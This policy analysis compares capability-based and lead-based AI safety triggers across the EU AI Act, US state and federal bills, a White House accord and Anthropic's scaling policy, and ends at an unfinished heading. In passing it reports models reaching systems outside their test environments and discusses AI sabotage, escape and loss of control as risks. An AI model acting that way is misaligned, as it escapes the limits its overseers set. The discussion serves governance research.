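# Minimum AI safety standards for all developers and stricter standards for leading systems

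## What is the difference between a safety floor and a standard for leaders?

An AI safety standard is a set of duties a developer must meet when it trains, uses or releases an AI system. Governments write some standards into law, and companies write others for themselves. Both kinds can apply equally to every developer or be stricter for some. Lawmakers and companies have mostly reserved the stricter duties for the most capable systems, because those could do the most harm if criminals misused them or developers lost control of them.

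"Most capable" can mean that a system is capable enough to do a particular dangerous thing, or that it is more capable than anyone else's. A rule based on the danger and a rule based on the ranking will often apply to the same company, so they are easy to confuse.

### Three developers under three rules

Developer A has the best system in the world. B's best system is about as good as A's was six months ago, and C's is about as good as A's was two years ago. The government is worried about a system that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a known biological weapon. (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, has a similar threshold.) A first built a system this capable three months ago. If nobody speeds up or slows down, B will build one three months from now and C in 21 months.

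The government has drafted two lists of duties. The basic list would require a developer to test each new model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, and report serious incidents. The strict list would add protection against theft of the model, safeguards that stop users from getting help with weapons, and a ban on release until the developer has made a convincing written case that the system is safe.

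Under a single standard, the government applies one list of requirements to every developer. If it picks the basic list, A can release a system that helps people build weapons, as long as A has run its tests and published its plan. If it picks the strict list, C has to pay for safeguards against a danger that its own system won't pose for almost two years.

A capability trigger applies the strict list to any developer whose system can do a specified thing, whether or not other developers' systems can do it too. Developer A must meet the strict list now. Developer B must meet the basic list for three more months and then the strict list. Developer C must meet the strict list starting in 21 months.

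A position trigger applies the strict list to a developer because it is ahead of the others. If developer A leads developers B and C, A must meet the strict list for as long as it stays ahead. B and C need to meet only the basic list, even after their own systems can help build weapons. If B overtakes A, the strict list applies to B instead, and A returns to the basic list even though its system is just as dangerous as before.

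If the order of the three never changes, the strict list applies as follows:

| Rule | A year ago | Today | In four months | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single strict standard | A, B and C | A, B and C | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Capability trigger | nobody | A | A and B | A, B and C |
| Position trigger | A | A | A | A |

The floor is the minimum safety standard that every developer in scope must meet, here the basic list. The leader standard is the stricter one for the developer or system that is ahead, and the gap is the difference between the two standards. The lead is how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival, in months or in units of capability. A's lead is six months, and C's position doesn't affect it. B and C are followers. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given time, currently A's.

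A capability trigger also creates a gap in requirements, but the gap closes once developer C crosses the capability threshold, because the strict list is then the floor for all three developers. Under a position trigger, the gap lasts as long as there is a leader.

A government in this situation has to decide whether the leader standard should differ from the floor and, if so, how the gap should change with the lead. For example, it must decide whether A should take the same precautions when it is two weeks ahead as when it is two years ahead. B and C will adjust their plans to whatever A has to do, so a strategic model of the race needs a way to represent two standards and a changing lead.

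### When the two triggers agree and when they don't

A new dangerous ability will usually appear first in the best system, so the capability trigger and the position trigger will then apply to the same developer. The triggers also overlap because dangerous abilities are hard to foresee. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that nobody can reliably predict which planned model will have them, and thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art models could. On that view, a developer's position is evidence of what its system might be able to do, so people who can't yet measure a capability can use a position trigger instead of a capability trigger.

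The overlap ends when a follower's system reaches the dangerous level of capability. In four months B's system can do what A's can do today, but a trigger based only on position exempts B from the stricter standard. That could be reasonable if the world has used the interval to prepare, for instance by stockpiling treatments or screening orders for dangerous DNA. Anderljung and colleagues expected that better defences would change which models need regulating. But six months is a short time to build such defences, and the exemption doesn't depend on whether anyone has built them.

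A position trigger also fails when the leader's system is still harmless. A year ago A was ahead and could not have helped anyone build a weapon, but the trigger would still have made it meet the strict list. Anderljung and colleagues described a softer rule, which would regulate only models likely to exceed the most capable model that testers have shown to be safe. The threshold then rises as evidence comes in. They conceded that it is hard to judge in advance whether a new model is likely to exceed the safe one, because it can be weaker on most measures and still have a better algorithm or better data.

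Existing rules mix absolute and relative triggers. The EU AI Act uses a relative test when it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Anthropic's commitment to delay its own work applies only if it has both a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

The word "frontier" is ambiguous because it can describe how dangerous a model is or how it ranks against others. Anderljung and colleagues define a "frontier AI" model as a highly capable general model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They also quote a definition by rank, which covers models "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models". Two people can therefore agree that frontier models need strict rules but disagree about whether a particular model is one.

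### What a standard can demand, and of whom

Most standards begin with testing. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, reports that the EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. A standard can also require developers to secure the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the system. Signatories of the EU code must at least defend them against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth of the think tank RAND's five security levels for systems that could automate the work of top research teams.

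Safeguards against misuse include filters that block requests for weapons help, along with evidence that users can't reliably get around them. With a written argument for safety, unlike a checklist, the developer has to persuade a reader that serious harm is unlikely, by whatever means it chooses. Anthropic now prefers such arguments for future systems because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid, but it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

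The last demand is delay. Some companies' own safety frameworks include deleting a model's weights, while others stop at pausing development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Governments can impose delay too. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Unlike the other demands, delay directly reduces the leader's lead. If A waits two months and B keeps working, A loses a third of its lead.

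All of these duties can apply to a model, a company or a country. The EU's extra duties depend on a model's properties. California's SB 53 applies to developers, with stricter duties for those that have very large training runs and annual revenue above $500 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A rule about companies can easily cover systems that A uses internally and never sells, while a rule about models can exempt A's small, old systems.

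The size of the lead also depends on whether the leader is a company or a country. Suppose A and B are both American and C is the best developer in China. Then A leads B by six months, while the United States leads China by two years. A leader standard scaled to the lead would set different requirements depending on which lead it used.

### Why laws count computation

A capability trigger requires someone to establish what a system can do, and nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Lawmakers have therefore turned to training compute as a proxy, because developers know it in advance. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators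 presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about what 53,000 of these chips would perform in a week at full speed. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons to base the threshold on training compute. Most importantly, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can easily estimate the compute before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the model. The threshold also spares small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation alone cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶.

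Training compute is linked to potential harm through three loose correlations. Compute predicts how well a model does on its training objective, that performance predicts what the model can do, and what it can do predicts how much harm it might cause. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Companies have also been getting more out of models by letting them reason for longer when they answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

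Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and that capability tests should then determine which safeguards those models need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute is too poor a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. This seems right, and it means that a law with a compute threshold but no capability tests has only the first step of a capability trigger.

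Compute can also serve as a proxy for how close a model is to the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared fixed thresholds with "frontier-connected" ones, which cover any model within some distance of the largest training run to date. They took the total compute likely to go into AI, divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017–2023, and counted the models above each threshold. Their median forecast was 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and the number added each year kept growing. They forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a wide range of 6 to 35.

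If training compute grows fourfold a year and the companies' lag in compute matches their lag in capability, B's largest run in the example would use half as much compute as A's, and C's would use a sixteenth as much. The factor-of-ten rule would then cover A and B but not C. A position trigger can therefore cover a leading group rather than a single company, though here it would mean treating B as a leader. Kumar and Manning noted that a steady count is convenient for a regulator with a fixed staff. They said that whether it is also good for safety depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier.

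### Absolute and marginal risk

The two triggers are based on two measures of risk. Absolute risk is the total chance of serious harm from a developer's systems. Marginal risk is the harm those systems add to what rivals' systems would cause anyway.

A developer's absolute risk can be much larger than its marginal risk. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post attacking the idea of marginal risk, imagined several reckless developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system. The first such system decides everyone's fate and has a 10% chance of being safe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. With two, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, so the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. With three, it is 89.28%. The third developer therefore has an absolute risk of 72%, the risk if it were the only developer, but a marginal risk of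 2.88 percentage points. By symmetry, each of the three can truthfully report that it adds less than three points.

When risks are small and independent, a model's marginal risk is almost as large as its absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model could double the probability of an escape.

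A capability trigger fits absolute risk, because what a system can do doesn't depend on what other systems can do. A position trigger is easier to defend in terms of marginal risk. If only developer A's system can help build a weapon, all of the danger from that system is additional. Once that help is freely available, developer B's system adds less. But this assumes that A's safeguards are weak. If A meets the strict standard and B meets only the basic one, an attacker may be able to get help from B's system that A's would refuse, so B's marginal risk is nearly as high as its absolute risk. Combining a strict standard for leaders with a low floor can therefore increase the marginal risk from followers.

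Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, the world one compares against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which they mean. If the baseline includes rivals' latest models, it shifts with each new release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that absolute risk across the industry could then rise undetected. *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each add one percent in a month, which raises the total by ten percent.

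## Which laws already ask more of leading developers?

The European Union and three American states have passed laws with stricter duties for the developers of the largest AI models. These laws sort developers by training compute, and the state laws also use revenue. None of them measures a developer's lead, so a developer in the stricter tier has the same duties whether it is two weeks or two years ahead of its nearest rival.

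| Law | Lower tier | Duties | Upper tier | What the upper tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Every general-purpose model on the EU market | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, evaluations, safeguards, security, incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models at 10²⁶ FLOP | Report on each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | The same developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, reports on internal use, fines |
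| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Much as in California | More detailed framework, ownership filings |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Much as in California | Independent audits, ownership filings |

### The European Union

The EU has the widest lower tier. It covers all general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough indicator that a model qualifies. Developers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The lower tier doesn't require tests for dangerous abilities, and almost all of the EU's rules on catastrophic risk apply only to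 the upper tier.

That tier covers models with "systemic risk", and a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to belong there. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also move a smaller model into the tier based on other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users. This makes the EU's rule closer to a capability trigger than the state laws, which use fixed numbers.

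The code of practice spells out what upper-tier developers should do. Kodama and Chen list the risks that signatories must assess and manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators for a new model. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a theft of model weights, and ten days to report a death. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did, but must then show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission can enforce the rules from August 2026, including by fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

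Within the upper tier, some duties grow with a model's capabilities. Each signatory chooses which kinds of attackers it will defend its models against, but it has to take the models' current and expected capabilities into account. A developer with a more dangerous model should therefore prepare for stronger attackers. If developer A's model stays the same and developer B falls further behind, A's security duties don't change.

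The code also has an exemption that works a little like a position trigger. A signatory can skip the external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already gone through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks and have no known difference in design or behaviour that would make it riskier. So a developer may be able to skip the external evaluation unless it moves beyond the models already assessed.

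To claim the exemption using a rival's model as the reference, a developer would need to know that model's design, abilities and safeguards in detail, which is unlikely unless the rival has published the weights. Most developers will therefore compare a new model with their own older ones. The exemption also has no intermediate levels, so a model slightly beyond the reference needs the same external evaluation as one far beyond it.

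### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws don't apply to most developers. California's rules for frontier developers don't cover a company that stays below 10²⁶ FLOP in training, whatever its model can do. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting one model's training into stages.

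SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires every developer above that threshold to publish a report with each new model and to protect staff who warn about catastrophic risks. These developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A company with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and secures its models' weights. The state can fine the company up to $1 million each time it violates that framework. The company must give staff a way to raise concerns anonymously. It must also send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

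California makes these companies keep their promises but mostly lets them choose what to promise, so a company that promises strict safeguards takes on more legal risk than one that promises weak ones. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the upper tier. A small developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk this fine, because the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote covers only large developers.

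New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the normal deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and requires more detail in the frameworks. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and by late July the sponsors of a federal bill were counting it among existing state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both states allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. Illinois goes furthest by also requiring large developers to undergo independent audits. An auditor can tell the state whether a company follows its framework, while California would have to learn this from the company or a whistleblower.

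### The bills before Congress

The main federal bill grew out of the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Future of Privacy Forum noted that even the lower tier applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million. The draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, within a year and then every six months.

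In July the sponsors turned the part about frontier models into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its cosponsor Scott Franklin said that it "recognizes that not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text had three tiers:

- Frontier developers, meaning any that trained a model past 10²⁶ FLOP, would publish reports on their models and report incidents within 72 hours.
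- Large developers would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo an independent audit every year. The bill set this tier's thresholds at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- Very large developers would also keep a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. The thresholds rose to $5 billion and $10 billion, which would have covered roughly five companies.

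After a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the bill would also have let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, for 45 days at first and then for 90. This emergency power depended on how dangerous a model was, so it covered small developers too. But only the verification organisations for very large developers would have had to alert the secretary, so nobody would have been obliged to report a small lab's dangerous model.

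By early December Trahan had revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and two competing proposals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

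The three proposals differ most in what a developer must do before release. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system under which developers could not release an advanced model without approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

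The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal with pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. The regulator could make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on the inputs to development. It could turn that power into a leader standard by limiting only A's growth, in which case B would catch up. If it set the same limit for both companies and both reached it, A would keep its lead. The draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, leaves this choice to the regulator, even though it has large effects on the race. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is three times A's lead over B.

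### The White House Accord

In August 2026, leading companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia also voluntarily agreed to let the federal government review frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the review framework, including its thresholds and the models it covers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it contains a position trigger, and smaller developers can't tell when they would come under review.

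The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is public. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
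2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these teams and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The language about hacking was clearly a response to incidents, recently disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

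The third and fourth layers go beyond California's law, which requires neither an outside auditor nor a board committee. But the accord leaves out most of what would make a standard strict. Its four layers don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop, a required level of security, or a condition for release. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if the company set weak goals for them.

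The accord also creates no legal duty. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message as "police yourselves". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". The text allows that laws might follow, and the White House's SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues reported.

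The accord's list of six signatories is a crude way to identify leading developers. It includes Nvidia, which mainly sells chips and isn't competing for the best model, but omits Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. The same four layers apply to all six signatories, so the accord is best understood as a minimum standard for part of the leading group, with no extra requirements for whichever company is ahead.

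### What would a longer lead change?

Suppose B's research stalls and A's lead grows from six months to two years, while A's own system, spending and revenue stay the same. A's duties would not change in California, New York or Illinois, or under the accord. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, A could move up a tier if its lead brought in enough customers, but only because its revenue would have grown.

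In the EU, a growing lead could even reduce the follower's duties, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. If A pulls two years ahead, B can argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones and doesn't belong in the upper tier. B's duties might then shrink, which would widen the gap between the two developers' duties without adding to A's.

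B would probably lose that argument. Its model would still be above 10²⁵ FLOP and so presumed to carry systemic risk, and B would have to persuade the Commission that it was an exception. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the Commission would have good reason to refuse.

Lawmakers could have practical reasons for ignoring how far a developer is ahead of its rivals. A company knows its own compute and revenue, and a regulator can audit both. To calculate a lead, the regulator would need to know what every rival has built, including secret models. Companies would also struggle to plan for a duty that changed whenever a competitor released a model. These are reasons to prefer simple triggers, but they don't show that a developer two years ahead should take the same precautions as one two weeks ahead.

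### Where compute and revenue go wrong

The thresholds only roughly separate leading developers from the rest. Suppose developer A's largest training run used 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the earlier example's assumptions, B's used half as much and C's used a sixteenth, or about 6 × 10²⁵. The EU's threshold puts all three in the upper tier. California's covers A and B but not C, which seems right for now. But if C's compute grows fourfold a year, C will cross California's threshold in about four months, roughly 17 months before its system can help anyone build a weapon.

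A compute threshold can also miss a capable model, which is more dangerous than including a weak one. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with 37 billion parameters used to process each token. At six operations per parameter per token, the usual rule of thumb, the training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. The Commission could have put such a model in the upper tier on other evidence, but California's law has no such option. Compute thresholds will miss more capable models as algorithms improve.

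Revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but it is a poor guide to what the company has built. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up that earned $100 million in 2026 and built the world's best system in January 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 2028, even if it earned billions in 2027.

Some leading labs might have almost no revenue. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold anything. Under the June draft of the federal bill, a lab like this could have trained the world's most powerful model without having to report even an incident, because it fell below the revenue floor. The July bill removed the revenue floor from the lowest tier and added a test of AI development spending for the higher tiers, worded so that a company's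 accounting choices wouldn't affect the total. Spending is a better measure than revenue here because a lab has to pay for its research before it can sell the results.

Conversely, a rich company could enter California's upper tier with a mediocre model. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million, which a large bank could easily afford. A bank that trained a model with that much computation would be in the same tier as the best AI companies.

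That error does little harm when the duties are light, because the bank would just have to write a framework and send some reports. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, the same error could hold up a harmless product for months. Lawmakers can use crude thresholds when the upper tier mostly requires disclosure, but they need better ones if it requires approval. California's upper tier covers only developers with both high compute and high revenue, so a developer below either threshold escapes it. A law that covered developers with either high compute or high spending would include more harmless companies but miss fewer leaders.

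### Should the law cover companies or models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan want statutes to cover large developers, which would avoid many of these problems because the law wouldn't have to rank individual models. Another strength of their approach is that a test of a company's overall spending would cover a company that trained ten models at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. That company would never cross California's threshold, even though its total computation would be five times the threshold.

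Company-based rules also suit leading developers. A developer's best system is often one that it uses internally and hasn't released, and its lead may be largest there. The EU's duties apply to models on the EU market, so they can miss that system while the developer only uses it internally. California, by contrast, requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use. Some precautions, such as a board committee or an anonymous reporting channel, only make sense for a whole organisation. Network security is another, because an intruder may be able to steal several models at once.

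The main objection to company-based rules is that the danger comes from what a system can do, and a small company's system can do as much harm as a large one's. A small lab might discover a better algorithm or train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the rules require strong safeguards only at large companies, attackers can go to the small ones. Defenders of company-based rules can reply that frontier research is so expensive that few small companies will reach the dangerous level first. They are probably right, but the companies that follow matter too. B reaches that level only six months after A, and DeepSeek showed how cheaply a follower can get close.

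A sensible law would use each trigger for different duties. It can use company size or spending to determine who needs audits, secure networks, board oversight and regular reports on internal systems, since these are duties of an organisation and take money to set up. It should use a system's capabilities to determine which safeguards the system needs before release, whoever built it. A small developer that can't afford those safeguards shouldn't release the system, just as a small drug company that can't afford trials can't sell its medicine.

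## What do developers promise to do when they are ahead or behind?

The laws apply regardless of the size of a developer's lead, but some companies have made promises that depend on it. Anthropic's are the most detailed. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company would delay an extremely capable system while it had a clear lead, but it makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on 2 December.

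### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Until February 2026, Anthropic made a single set of promises about its own models. Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 lists separately what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

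| What a system can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with RAND's fourth level of security |
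| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on its systems' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI systems won't do this |
| Automate AI research | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, and outside review of its risk reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious staff and the AI itself |

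Both lists use capability triggers. In the first and third rows, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations anyway, though it doesn't guarantee this. In the last row, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk and says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. The two lists therefore differ most for the most dangerous systems.

Anthropic justifies the split by describing a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what every developer does, so one developer acting alone can't reduce it as much as all of them could together. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough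 to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it released version 3.0: its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed one of the old thresholds, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. RAND had judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

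Anthropic's earlier promises also had an escape clause in a footnote, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version allowed it to do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

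Williams and Freund think Anthropic has changed its default safeguards. It used to plan on strict future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals didn't match them. Now it plans on weaker ones, which it will strengthen only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the old rule required Anthropic to keep the strict safeguards in that case and the new one makes them optional.

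### What a clear lead requires

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments about competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, a much higher bar than the biological threshold that developer A crossed in the earlier example. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if better algorithms and more compute normally make training nine times as effective in a year, they would have to make it about 81 times as effective.

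The first commitment applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant", so suppose that both mean three months. If developer A adopts the policy and reaches this level six months before B, it may have to wait up to three months for a convincing argument. With a lead of two years it may have to wait up to 21 months, and with a lead of two weeks it doesn't have to wait. A longer lead only lengthens the time A must hold back without a convincing argument, and doesn't raise the standard the argument must meet. If A still has no such argument when B is three months behind, the commitment lapses,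 and A can carry on with a system that is as dangerous as before.

The wording also makes the delay easier to end than to start. Anthropic must have clear evidence of a lead before the commitment applies, but it can end the delay as soon as it no longer believes it has one.

The second commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has the risk under control. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and will delay its own work until it does. The commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors is careless, so Anthropic wouldn't have to match a company with excellent safeguards if another company at the same stage had none.

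The third commitment is broader but weaker. It applies at any level of capability, whether Anthropic is ahead or behind. If a competitor adopts a measure that reduces the main risks significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could do the same at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result. Anthropic won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

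### Where the promises stop

None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model and a close rival has weak safeguards. The collective action argument describes this situation, which may be the most dangerous one because two developers would have such systems and perhaps neither could show that they were safe. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it can't tell how close or how careful its rivals are, and it admits that it will often lack this information. A lead doesn't matter below the research threshold, so a company with this policy could be two years ahead with a model just short of that threshold and have no obligations beyond its ordinary plans.

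In April 2026, after readers had found the wording unclear, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Anthropic also says in the current text that in cases the appendix doesn't cover, it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said in November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

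Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of a lead, so it probably slowed down when its policy didn't require it to. A company can evidently do more than it has promised, but Anthropic chose the length of this delay itself, and rivals and regulators have little reason to count on another voluntary delay.

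Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses any model that "advances the frontier" for research on more capable models. If that means the whole industry's frontier, the wait is the simplest kind of position trigger, because it lasts 14 days however far ahead the company is.

The commitments about highly capable models may already matter. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part is the threshold for automated research, Anthropic now has to ask whether it has a clear lead.

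### Going ahead because rivals will

A company that presses on with a dangerous system will probably argue that its marginal risk is small. Anthropic has attached extra duties to this argument. They apply if it finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The risk report that it publishes every three to six months must then explain:

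- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve it. Both bodies are outside the management, but they would still be judging a comparison made by Anthropic's own staff, and some of the systems compared are ones that rivals keep secret.

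Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also ask for a review at other times. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. That should make it harder for the industry's total risk to rise unnoticed.

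### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

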